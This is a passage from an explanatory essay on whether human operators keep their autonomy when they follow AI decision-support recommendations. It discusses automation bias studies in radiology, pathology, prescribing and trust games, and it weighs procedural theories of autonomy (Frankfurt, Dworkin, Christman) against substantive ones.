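# Procedural and substantive accounts of human autonomy in AI-assisted decisions

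## The operator, the recommendation and the two accounts

A decision-support system is software that gives an alert, a score or a recommendation to a human who formally decides, such as a doctor with a scan, a loan officer with a credit file or a caseworker with a claim for benefits. The human can usually reject the suggestion, but philosophers disagree about what else must be true for the decision to count as that person's own. Their disagreement continues an older one about human autonomy. In procedural accounts, autonomy depends on how a person arrived at a choice, while in substantive accounts it also depends on the person's values, skills, self-regard or social position.

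Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe an invented case in which an experienced radiologist works with a system that flags lung nodules, small growths visible on a scan, as benign or suspicious. The system classifies one nodule as benign, which here means discharging the patient without follow-up. The radiologist sees that the nodule has spiculated edges, fine spikes running into the surrounding tissue, and the patient has a significant smoking history. The radiologist knows that both are well-established warning signs and judges that the nodule is probably not benign, but discharges the patient anyway, believing that the system is the better authority.

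Spiculation and smoking are real warning signs. *Incidence and risk factors for malignancy*, a 2026 meta-analysis of single lung nodules found by chance, puts the odds of cancer 3.67 times as high for spiculated nodules as for others, and 2.12 times as high for smokers. There is also some reason to trust the software. *Malignancy risk stratification for pulmonary nodules*, a 2025 study, compared a commercial deep-learning score with the Brock model, a statistical formula that includes spiculation among its inputs. According to the 2026 review *Emerging technologies in thoracic surgery*, the deep-learning score did better, with an area under the curve of 0.92 to 0.93, which is the chance that the software ranks a random malignant nodule above a random benign one. The review also warns that such models can do worse when they move to a new hospital. With the commercial product, a reader marks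 the nodule on the scan and the program analyses that region. If the invented system works the same way, its input included the spiculated edges but not the smoking history, so the radiologist had at least one relevant fact that the software lacked.

In an obvious sense, the decision was the radiologist's own. The radiologist had the authority to order more tests, nobody interfered, and the discharge carries the radiologist's name. But the radiologist's own reading of the evidence favored the opposite decision and made no difference to what happened to the patient, so anyone who had seen only the system's label could have predicted the outcome.

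Four parties have a part in a decision like this one. The operator, here the radiologist, makes or approves the decision with the system's output in front of them. The decision subject, here the patient, is the person the decision is about. Patients have always relied on someone who knows more than they do. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a paper on AI-assisted care, adds that clinicians and patients both increasingly depend on systems for what they know. The vendor builds the system and decides, for instance, how suspicious a nodule must look before the software flags it. The employing institution buys the system and decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour and what happens when a radiologist disagrees with the label.

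Operators do not always have a say in those choices, but the American Medical Association's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) reports that 85 percent of US physicians want to be consulted or directly involved when their workplace adopts AI. The full report, the association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), covers 1,692 physicians, more than 80 percent of whom use AI at work, mostly for documentation and summaries. The nodule case therefore represents a smaller and more consequential part of medical AI than the overall usage figure suggests.

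### What autonomy means

Autonomy is self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts its usual conditions into two families. Competence conditions cover abilities such as rational thought and self-control, as well as the absence of systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the desires and values a person acts on be in some sense their own, which many theorists spell out as a capacity to reflect on and endorse them. Autonomy in this sense differs from freedom, which concerns whether anything stops a person from acting, as nothing did in the radiologist's case.

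In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) apply both conditions to people who work with decision-support systems. For these people, competence is the ability to make informed judgments within their field. To illustrate authenticity, they borrow an example from the philosopher Karlan, in which a hiring manager uses an AI filter to cut 250 applicants for a junior post to five or six. Such filters tend to worsen human biases. If the manager is committed to treating every candidate fairly, she may have acted against her own values without noticing, even if she is skilled at judging the remaining candidates.

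A person can also be autonomous in general but lack autonomy in one area of life. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the addicted smoker who manages the rest of their affairs well. The distinction matters for operators because other people may take over decisions for someone who lacks autonomy in general, such as a young child, and nobody proposes doing that for radiologists. The worry about operators is limited to one domain, and even there a loss of autonomy need not be bad. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who can no longer write certain code alone may have lost nothing important, provided that programmer and assistant together produce better code than the programmer used to. They consider it much more serious to lose autonomy in decision-making or control over one's values.

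Having the capacity for autonomy is different from using it. Joel Feinberg distinguished four meanings of autonomy: a capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, an ideal of character, and a set of rights over one's own life. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, likewise treat exercise as a separate part of autonomy, so a person who has the developed capacity, and whom others recognise as having it, is still not fully autonomous if they don't use it. The radiologist had the capacity, since they noticed the edges and knew what the edges meant, but it is unclear whether they exercised it in this one discharge. Jovchevski and colleagues direct their arguments at autonomy as a condition of particular actions like this one.

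In *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, Brown (2025) considers patients who depend on doctors and concludes that dependence on experts is not troubling for autonomy on its face. Brown does see a threat in the limits of medical expertise and in how little patients can do in practice except defer. The radiologist, unlike these patients, had the training to form a view and had formed one. They then engaged in epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgment as more authoritative than one's own because of whose judgment it is. Jovchevski and colleagues allow that such deference to software can be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that people cannot check.

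### The two accounts

On a procedural account, a choice is autonomous if it comes from the right process of reflection, whatever its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes an internal process in which a person examines their motives, beliefs and values and revises their preferences accordingly, or at least has the capacity to do so. Theorists add conditions on the person's rationality and on outside interference. Much of the account's appeal is its neutrality, since an observer cannot declare a choice non-autonomous merely because it is unwise. The radiologist's autonomy therefore does not depend on whether the nodule turns out to be harmless. The clash between the radiologist's judgment and their action does count against their autonomy. A colleague who had studied the system's record, and had decided after reflection to follow it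 whenever they disagreed with it, might discharge the same patient and be autonomous on this account.

On a substantive account, autonomy requires more than the right process. Depending on the version, it also requires certain values, attitudes towards oneself, competences or social conditions. Jovchevski and colleagues develop a version based on self-regard. They argue that an operator who follows the system against the evidence may not see themselves as a legitimate authority on the task, and that without this self-regard the action is not autonomous, however consistent the operator's beliefs. They attribute the lack of self-regard largely to the workplace and the standing it gives the software. The reflective colleague from the previous paragraph could fail this test if years of being second-guessed had made the policy of following the system look reasonable. Because the account judges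 more than the process, it loses some neutrality. Critics have long complained that substantive theories reserve the word "autonomous" for choices the theorist finds acceptable, and a critic of AI could similarly dismiss any operator who trusts a system more than the critic does as non-autonomous.

Jovchevski and colleagues write that operators need "epistemic and normative resources" to regard themselves as legitimate decision-makers, and a workplace may or may not supply them. Epistemic resources are the information, skill, feedback and time an operator needs to judge whether a recommendation is right. For the radiologist, they would include information about what happened to earlier patients whom the system had cleared, and enough time to look at each scan twice. Normative resources are the recognised authority, shared standards and protection that let an operator disagree with a recommendation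 and answer for doing so, such as a department rule that the radiologist's reading prevails and some assurance that an unnecessary follow-up scan will not count against them.

In *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians*, physicians similarly said in interviews and focus groups that professional autonomy becomes meaningful only when a doctor is willing and able to exercise it. They most often saw AI as reducing their scope to exercise it, though the study recorded only perceptions and did not measure whether anyone's decisions had changed. Willingness and ability are separate requirements, and a doctor who has the right to override the system may still lack either one.

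A defender of the procedural account can agree that all these resources matter, because time and feedback, like sleep, help people reflect. The accounts differ on whether a person who lacks the resources but still reflects well is autonomous. That person is autonomous on a procedural account, but not on the more demanding substantive accounts, which treat the missing conditions as part of autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren take a middle position. They treat self-respect and recognition by others as parts of autonomy, and material, legal and informational resources as requirements for autonomy but not parts of it.

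### Two meanings of "procedural"

The word "procedural" is ambiguous here. Philosophers use it to describe an inner process of reflection, while regulators and managers use it for an external step, such as a signature, a right to override the system, or a patient's consent to its use. Such a step is a formal safeguard, meaning that an auditor can check that it took place without looking at anyone's reasoning. Jovchevski and colleagues use the word in both senses, defending a "proceduralist" argument about the operator's beliefs and later worrying that compulsory prompts to reflect could decay into "procedural compliance".

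The outer step and reflection can each occur without the other. A caseworker who has a working override button but approves two hundred flagged claims in an afternoon without opening one has completed the outer step without reflecting. A doctor who weighs a risk score against the patient's history and rejects it for good reasons has reflected, even if the hospital never asked for a signature or told the patient that the software existed.

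So a log full of signatures is weak evidence of autonomy on the procedural account, even though sign-off is also called procedural. The radiologist's discharge would look impeccable in such a log. The reverse mistake is to read every complaint about rubber-stamping as an argument for the substantive account, when a procedural theorist has just as much reason to object to the practice.

### Two questions about legitimacy

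Even a fully autonomous operator may lack the right to decide. Power over others is legitimate when it is morally permissible for someone to hold and use it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, treat legitimacy as a relation between decision-makers and decision subjects. They define power broadly, as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. By this definition, operators hold power, as do the firms and specialists who design and deploy the system. Their example is COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in American pretrial detention. Its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state. Judges' power changed too, because they could now base a decision on a score whose workings were opaque. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that both changes create a new relation of power that needs its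 own justification. Accuracy does not provide one, because judging a case correctly does not give a person the right to decide it.

Perceived legitimacy is affected people's belief that a power is rightful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this descriptive use of the term to the sociologist Max Weber, who explained stable rule by people's faith in it. The belief can be mistaken, as Stone and Mittelstadt show with Enron and Volkswagen, which seemed upstanding until their misconduct came out. They expect such mistakes to be more likely with automated systems, which give an illusion of objectivity and often belong to firms that keep the details private. A patient's confidence in a radiologist who works with AI is therefore only weak evidence that the arrangement is rightful.

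The word "legitimate" has now appeared in two senses. Jovchevski and colleagues ask whether operators can regard themselves as a legitimate authority. That question is about operators' relation to their own judgment, which on a substantive account is part of their autonomy. Stone and Mittelstadt ask whether a power is legitimate, which concerns what the operator or the vendor may do to somebody else. The two questions can have different answers. A benefits official may feel fully entitled to cut off a claimant based on a fraud score that no law or public body authorised. The radiologist may hold a licence, a hospital post and the patient's consent, and still not feel entitled to overrule a label on a screen.

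## How operators respond to a system's advice

A system's output gives the operator a cue, which may be an alert, a label, a score or the absence of an alert. The operator may then look for other evidence, work out what it means and weigh it against the cue before deciding whether to follow or override the cue. The radiologist who discharged the patient with the spiculated nodule had looked at the scan and read it correctly, so any mistake was in how the radiologist weighed the scan against the cue.

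Researchers who studied pilots sorted mistakes by what the system had done. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the system gave no warning. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude, although the altimeter plainly shows a departure from the flight plan. In a commission error, the operator acts on a wrong cue although other available information contradicts it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the title term for errors of both kinds that happen when people rely on a system's cues instead of actively looking for information.

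An operator can make either error with or without having looked at other evidence, so Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak from strong automation bias. Weak automation bias, which they regard as negligence, means following a system's cue without checking accessible evidence against it. Strong automation bias, which they regard as epistemic deference, means following the cue after attending to such evidence, because the operator trusts the system more than it warrants. In both, the contrary evidence must be accessible, which they take to mean that someone with the right expertise could have recognised it with enough mental effort. A caseworker who has forty seconds for each claim does not show automation bias by missing a letter deep in the file, because the workload made the letter inaccessible.

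Psychologists have two main explanations for these errors. The cognitive-effort explanation is that people avoid mental work where they can, and a cue offers them a shortcut. The overtrust explanation is that they believe the system is better than it is. Overtrust better explains strong automation bias, because someone who overtrusts a system may look carefully and still side with it, whereas someone who is saving effort stops looking.

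### Operators who do not check

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) describes an early flight-simulator experiment in which crews handled an engine emergency with either a paper or an electronic checklist. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75 percent of pilots obeyed an automated checklist that told them to shut down the wrong engine, while 25 percent made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Mosier and colleagues concluded that more automatic checklists discourage crews from gathering information. The software was far simpler than a modern decision-support system, but many later researchers built on the experiment.

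In another simulation, the alert system gave pilots a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. The magazine suggests that self-doubt may explain this better than faith in the computer, since pilots who haven't been following events closely may assume they missed something.

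Experiments with students show the checking step more clearly. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simple flight task with 100 events that needed a response. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid and had to watch the gauges. At six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. Overall, students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others.

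Skitka then tested whether people discount contrary evidence or fail to look at it. Seventy students read about an emergency in which a computer indicated a problem in one engine and the gauges indicated a problem in the other. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. The average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Individuals leaned one way or the other, but most choices followed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from a failure to check for contrary evidence.

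That conclusion supports the cognitive-effort explanation, but the design did not fairly test the rival explanation, overtrust. Overtrust means overestimating a system, and these students could not overestimate the system's reliability because the experimenter had just told them what it was. The flight task offers mixed evidence about overtrust. Students there estimated the aid's reliability at about 82 percent when it was 94 percent, so they did not overestimate its reliability. But those who believed that following the aid made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring, made more errors of both kinds.

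Prescribing software produces the same errors in a medical setting. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each list of medicines contained one that was dangerous for the patient. Sometimes the software gave no alerts at all, and sometimes it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. In the remaining cases it missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The experimenters told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. In the simplest scenarios the students made these errors:

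| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine (omission) | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Withheld a safe medicine (commission) | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |

In the study by Lyell and colleagues, correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions. Incorrect alerts raised omission errors by 33 percentage points and commission errors by 66. Interruptions and longer cases made no clear difference to automation bias. Because the students were inexperienced and no real patient was at risk, Lyell and colleagues warn against treating the figures as rates for working hospitals.

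Jovchevski and colleagues treat this experiment as a case of weak automation bias. That is plausible, but Lyell and colleagues counted errors without reporting which students had opened the drug reference. Lyell and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which people made commission errors after viewing all the information they needed, a pattern known as "looking but not seeing". These people checked the information, so it is less apt to call them negligent. But they did not take it in, so it is hard to say that they weighed it and deferred to the system.

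### Operators who check and still follow

To find out whether people abandon a correct judgment after seeing advice, an experimenter needs to know what they thought beforehand. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) recorded this for 28 trained pathology experts in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen, which gave 560 assisted estimates. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true figure, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumor cells.

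In 67 of the 560 cases, the expert moved to the AI's side of the 25 percent line. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues count those 38 as automation bias, a rate of about 7 percent of all cases. They also made up about 57 percent of the 67 switches.

The 7 percent is low partly because the 560 includes every case in which the AI was right or the expert's first answer was wrong, and no harmful switch could happen in those. The 57 percent shows that the experts chose poorly when to change their answers. If they had kept their first answers in all 67 cases, they would have been right 38 times instead of 29, although a gap that small could easily be chance. Rosbach and colleagues also found the experts largely unwilling to accept advice that contradicted their first judgment, whether or not the advice was correct.

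Despite the harmful switches, the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, their typical distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7. Both results are possible because an estimate can move closer to the truth without crossing the 25 percent line. The AI was a small image-recognition model that did very well on about half of the images but made substantial errors on the rest, so a better model would have given the experts fewer wrong estimates to follow.

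The experts worked against a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Harmful switches were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280 each, but the resulting errors were on average further from the true figure with it (27.8 points) than without it (19.4 points). With only 19 cases on each side, this difference is suggestive at best. Rosbach and colleagues add that the pressure on pathologists in practice comes from a pile of specimens, which may affect them differently from a countdown.

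Jovchevski and colleagues see strong automation bias in the 38 harmful switches because the experts gave up correct judgments. But the experts had made those judgments two weeks earlier, and any who had forgotten them may have been assessing the image afresh with the AI's number beside it. Some might also have changed their answers on a second look without AI. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so it cannot separate such changes from the effect of the advice.

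*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a fuller analysis of the same data, gives another reason for caution. It measured how far the experts moved towards the AI's estimates. The usual measure is the weight of advice, (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0 and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. In a statistical model built on this idea, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate 0.55. Under time pressure the weights were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.50.

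Suppose an expert first estimates 20 percent and the AI estimates 40. If the expert gives the advice a weight of 0.44, their second estimate is about 29 percent. This crosses the line, so the expert counts as having switched to the AI's answer, even though they gave their own view more weight. Some of the 38 harmful switches may be compromises of this sort. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that treats moving halfway towards an independent adviser as generally rational. But the experts also moved towards the AI when its estimates were poor, though less far.

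A trust game offers better evidence that people will act against their own judgment. Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner (2023) describe it in *Overtrust in Algorithms*. A player either keeps a sum of money or hands it to a partner. If the player hands it over, the sum triples, and the partner either keeps everything or returns half. Handing the money over therefore pays on average only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to share. Players know how the partner has behaved before, and in one round they also receive advice labelled as coming from an expert or an AI.

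Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) ran the experiment and reported it in *Trust and reliance on AI*. Jovchevski and colleagues single out the players who thought their partner was very likely to keep the money. Only 6 percent of them cooperated without advice, but 44 percent did when an AI supposedly recommended it. Advice attributed to an expert had no significant effect. *Trust and reliance on AI* reports that following the AI was often costly for the player and sometimes for others.

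These players had just assessed the partner, so forgetting cannot explain what they did. Schreck and colleagues also point out that players received the advice only once, so they had no experience showing that it was better than their own judgment. However, they may already have thought highly of AI, and generous players may have welcomed a reason to cooperate. This is still the clearest evidence here for strong automation bias, although 56 percent of the group refused the advice.

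The AI label does not always have this effect. In similar games reported in *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), players preferred human advice to advice from generative AI, were willing to pay more for it, and cooperated more after receiving it. These games also do not show how professionals treat a language model. The AI adviser in the trust game was a language model, but the players were recruited online, and the pathologists had a single number from an image model. A caseworker who reads a fluent written argument for refusing a claim may respond differently from either group. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) argues for systematically measuring people's reliance on language models, because the risks of that reliance add up if nobody measures it.

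### Operators who reject good advice

An operator can also trust a system too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount, avoid or override a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the system is more accurate than the person. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge it as the opposite of overtrust. Both are failures of calibration, the match between a person's trust in a system and its reliability.

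Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice*, found that rock-paper-scissors players often made too little use of an algorithm's recommendations, particularly if it had made errors early on. A system that happens to make errors in its first week on a hospital ward could lose the staff's trust in the same way, and patients would then miss the benefit of its later, better advice.

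In the prescribing experiment, which involved higher stakes, students overrode the alert and prescribed the dangerous medicine in 8.3 percent of the scenarios with correct alerts. They commonly explained that the patient needed treatment for the condition or was already taking the drug. These reasons were relevant but did not make the medicine safe. Lyell and colleagues concluded that the students had trouble recognising when the software was right as well as when it was wrong. The overrides probably did not all reflect aversion, since a student may reject one alert on its merits without distrusting the software in general.

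People sometimes show the opposite attitude, which psychologists call algorithm appreciation. People typically move about 30 percent of the way towards advice from other people, but Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants moved about 45 percent of the way towards advice from an algorithm. Schreck and colleagues suspect that framing explains part of the conflict, because changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm can reverse whether people follow one or the other. A single figure for how much people trust machines is therefore unlikely to hold across workplaces.

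An operator who dismisses every alert because of one memorable false alarm has also stopped weighing the evidence. This aversion is easy to overlook because an operator who overrides a system looks independent, and a supervisor who worries about rubber-stamping may take frequent overrides as a good sign. The pathology experiment has a similar gap, since Rosbach and colleagues counted how often experts accepted harmful advice but did not report how often they rejected advice that would have corrected them.

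### Low confidence and rational deference

Jovchevski and colleagues consider a sceptical reading of the harmful switches, in which the pathologists may have been unsure of their own estimates and may have found the AI useful before. Deferring to it would then be a reasonable response to their own limits, not a bias. Only operators who follow the system when they are sure it is wrong would show strong automation bias, and the sceptic doubts that many such people exist.

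Their first reply is that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and overtrust is trust that exceeds this. The operator's self-confidence may affect how much they rely on the system, but it does not change the system's reliability, so it cannot determine whether they rely on it too much. This is consistent with research showing that confidence influences behaviour. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), for example, cites evidence that people's reliance on AI may depend more on their confidence in themselves than on their confidence in the AI.

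The second reply uses the case of a loan officer who judges a small-business applicant to be probably creditworthy but isn't confident. An AI score labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system learned from data with too few gig workers, and the applicant's income is irregular in the way a gig worker's is. The officer still refuses the loan, citing good general experience with the system. Jovchevski and colleagues conclude that if the refusal proves mistaken, the officer was biased despite having low confidence in the initial judgment.

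The first reply is right about calibration but does not fully answer the sceptic. Whether to follow a system depends on how reliable it is compared with the operator, and an operator's low confidence can be a good sign that their judgment is poor. Suppose an officer judges 60 percent of applicants correctly and the system 80 percent, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the system is right with probability (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73 percent. An officer who knows this is sensible to defer, even when the system turns out to be wrong.

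The loan officer in the example, however, has a defeater, meaning information that gives a reason to doubt the system's output or its reliability in this case. If the system is right about only 50 percent of gig workers, the same calculation puts its chance of being right in a disagreement at 40 percent, and the officer should keep to their own view. Low confidence can justify deference in general, but it does not justify ignoring a known reason why the system may fail with this applicant. The officer who ignored the defeater reasoned badly even if the applicant later defaults, so their reasoning can be judged without waiting for the outcome.

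Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledged that the pathology experiment had not explicitly controlled for confidence, but the 2026 analysis includes it. The experts rated their confidence in each estimate on a five-point scale. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who were more confident when working alone later relied less on the AI, as the sceptic would expect, but the effect was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance was only about 0.12 lower at the top of the confidence scale than at the bottom. The analysis covers reliance in general and does not isolate the 38 harmful switches, so it weakens the sceptic's reading without ruling it out.

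Experts were more confident in their estimates on average with the AI than without it, and those who relied on it more were also more confident in the assisted estimates. An operator's confidence after seeing the advice is therefore a poor guide to whether they made up their own mind. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, but experience does not reliably protect operators. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

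### From behaviour to autonomy

In most of these experiments, the researchers recorded what people chose but learned much less about why. An operator who accepts a wrong recommendation may never have looked at the evidence, or may have looked without taking it in. They may also have compromised between their own judgment and the system's, or deferred because they had thought it through and decided to make that their policy, like the radiologist's reflective colleague. These differences matter on a procedural account of autonomy, but the decisions look identical in the data.

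Some operators follow a system they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS could reliably predict behaviour. They preferred to use the tools anyway because this reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Such deference is not automation bias because it does not come from overtrust, although someone who saw only the scores and the rulings could not distinguish the two.

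People who take the same action can also differ in how far they regard the choice as theirs, depending on how many options they had. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always listed six actions, but for some participants an AI system left only four, two or one available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt they had understood the situation less well. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

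An operator can feel responsible for a decision without having made it autonomously, and may be wrong about their own reasons. To judge whether a decision was autonomous, an observer would at least need to know what the operator thought before the cue appeared, which evidence they looked at afterwards, and why they did or didn't change their mind. The observer would need the same information when an operator overrides the system, since a doctor can reject a correct alert out of habit as easily as accept a wrong one.

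## Autonomy as a process of reflection

Procedural theorists offer a standard for judging the thinking behind a decision. They mostly write about addiction, marriage and upbringing, and ask whether a person's desires are that person's own. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this standard to an operator's beliefs, especially the belief that a system deserves trust.

### Frankfurt on identification

The best-known starting point is Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay on free will and personhood, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire lead to action. Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, but takes the drug anyway. The "wanton" addict does not care which desire he acts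 on, although he may plan cleverly to get the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. In Frankfurt's view, the willing addict takes the drug freely even though he could not have resisted it, because he has made the desire his own, which Frankfurt calls identifying with it.

Suppose three caseworkers accept a system's refusal of a claim because accepting is quickest. The first hates working this way but gives in at the end of a long day. The second has never considered whether speed is a good reason. The third has considered it and wants speed to guide decisions on routine claims, so only the third identifies with the motive. Frankfurt does not require the third caseworker to have thought well, since he allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake.

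Critics complain that "identify" is ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can mean acknowledging a trait as part of oneself or approving of it. Acknowledgment is too weak for autonomy, since people can acknowledge an addiction that controls them. Approval seems too strong, because people do not fully approve of many traits that are authentically theirs. A radiologist might correctly admit to deferring to software under pressure without approving of this tendency.

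### Dworkin and Christman on how motives form

Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, holds that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them, and adds that how they come to identify with those influences must meet procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, calls Dworkin's two conditions authenticity and procedural independence. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, procedural independence rules out internal obstacles such as psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning. Dworkin's followers then have to explain which conditioning is unacceptable, which has proved difficult.

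Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, concentrates on a desire's history. He imagines a woman from a culture that fiercely taught her to aspire only to serve her husband. She moves to a society full of opportunities and turns them all down. Nothing restrains her except her own desires, but Christman thinks that she is unfree because her upbringing never let her reflect on those desires in light of reasonable alternatives. In his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if four conditions hold:

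1. The person was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
2. The person did not resist that development while attending to it, or would not have resisted it if they had attended to it.
3. The lack of resistance did not come from something that inhibits reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, unless the person autonomously chose to be exposed to it.
4. The judgments involved in this reflection, and the desires that result, are minimally rational.

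Minimal rationality rules out obvious inconsistency, but it does not require a person's beliefs to be true or well supported. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christman later replaced the test of resistance with one of non-alienation. Under the newer test, a desire is authentic if the person could reflect critically on how it developed without rejecting or feeling repelled by it.

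### The three conditions and the radiologist

Jovchevski and colleagues sort the requirements of procedural theories into three conditions. The capacity condition requires people to have and use reflective abilities, including self-awareness and minimal rationality. The endorsement condition requires them to identify with their motives, or at least not feel alienated from them. The procedural independence condition requires that endorsement to be free from influences that subvert reflection, such as subliminal cues or coercion.

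The radiologist has the capacity to reflect, but may not have used it properly, since they acted on the label while still judging the nodule suspicious. Whether they endorsed the motive depends on how they would react to an honest account of what they did. One radiologist might be content to have relied on a system with a good record, while another might be dismayed. Independence depends on where their trust in the system came from. Nobody forced the radiologist, but their trust could have come from comparing the system's labels with biopsy results or from a sales presentation. Because the case leaves endorsement and independence open, Jovchevski and colleagues base both of their procedural arguments on the capacity condition.

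### Acting against one's own judgment

One of these arguments concerns consistency:

1. People act autonomously only if the beliefs guiding their action are not manifestly inconsistent, meaning that they could not easily bring the beliefs to mind and see that they conflict.
2. The radiologist is confident that the nodule is probably not benign, and therefore that the patient needs follow-up.
3. The radiologist discharges the patient without follow-up, believing that the system is the better authority.
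4. This action conflicts with the radiologist's own belief about what to do.
5. The discharge is therefore not autonomous.

The fourth step needs more support. Christman counts beliefs as consistent if they could all be true together, and it could be true both that a nodule looks malignant and that the software reads nodules better than the radiologist. The radiologist might also change their mind on seeing the label. Suppose their own reading puts the chance of cancer at 70 percent, and they believe a "benign" label is ten times as likely for a benign nodule as for a malignant one. If they treat the label as independent evidence, the chance falls to 7/(7 + 30), or about 19 percent. They now think the nodule is probably benign, but they would still contradict themselves by discharging the patient if they believed a 19 percent chance of cancer called for follow-up.

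So the argument works only if the radiologist still thinks, after taking the label into account, that the patient needs follow-up. Such a radiologist resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and most procedural theorists would agree that they have failed to govern themselves. Experiments have rarely produced a clear case of this. The students in Skitka's flight task knew that the gauges were always right, but Jovchevski and colleagues class their errors as weak automation bias, which involves not checking. A closer case is the players who judged that their partner would very likely keep the money but still cooperated on an AI's advice.

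Jovchevski and colleagues concede that the argument does not cover undecided operators. An operator who is unsure about a case and trusts the system more than themselves can follow it without contradiction. If they hold that trust autonomously, the action follows from their own deliberation. A harder case is the loan officer who deferred to the system despite knowing that it had too little data on gig workers. The officer was unsure about the applicant, so the argument as stated does not apply, but ignoring a known gap in the data may be inconsistent in a different way.

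### Trust that never changes

The other procedural argument is meant to cover undecided operators. It starts from Dworkin's idea that autonomous people can examine their motives critically and change them, and extends this to beliefs:

1. To hold a belief autonomously, a person must have the capacity to revise it when the facts call for it.
2. An operator's trust in a system rests largely on beliefs about how often its cues have been correct.
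3. An operator who uses the capacity for revision will therefore trust the system less as evidence of wrong cues builds up.
4. Some operators repeatedly give up correct judgments for wrong cues without trusting the system any less.
5. There is therefore reason to doubt that these operators are using the capacity, and that they act autonomously when they rely on the system.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues showing that people's trust in an automated aid can be only loosely related to evidence of its performance. Participants learned that the aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Those who were also told why the aid might err trusted it more.

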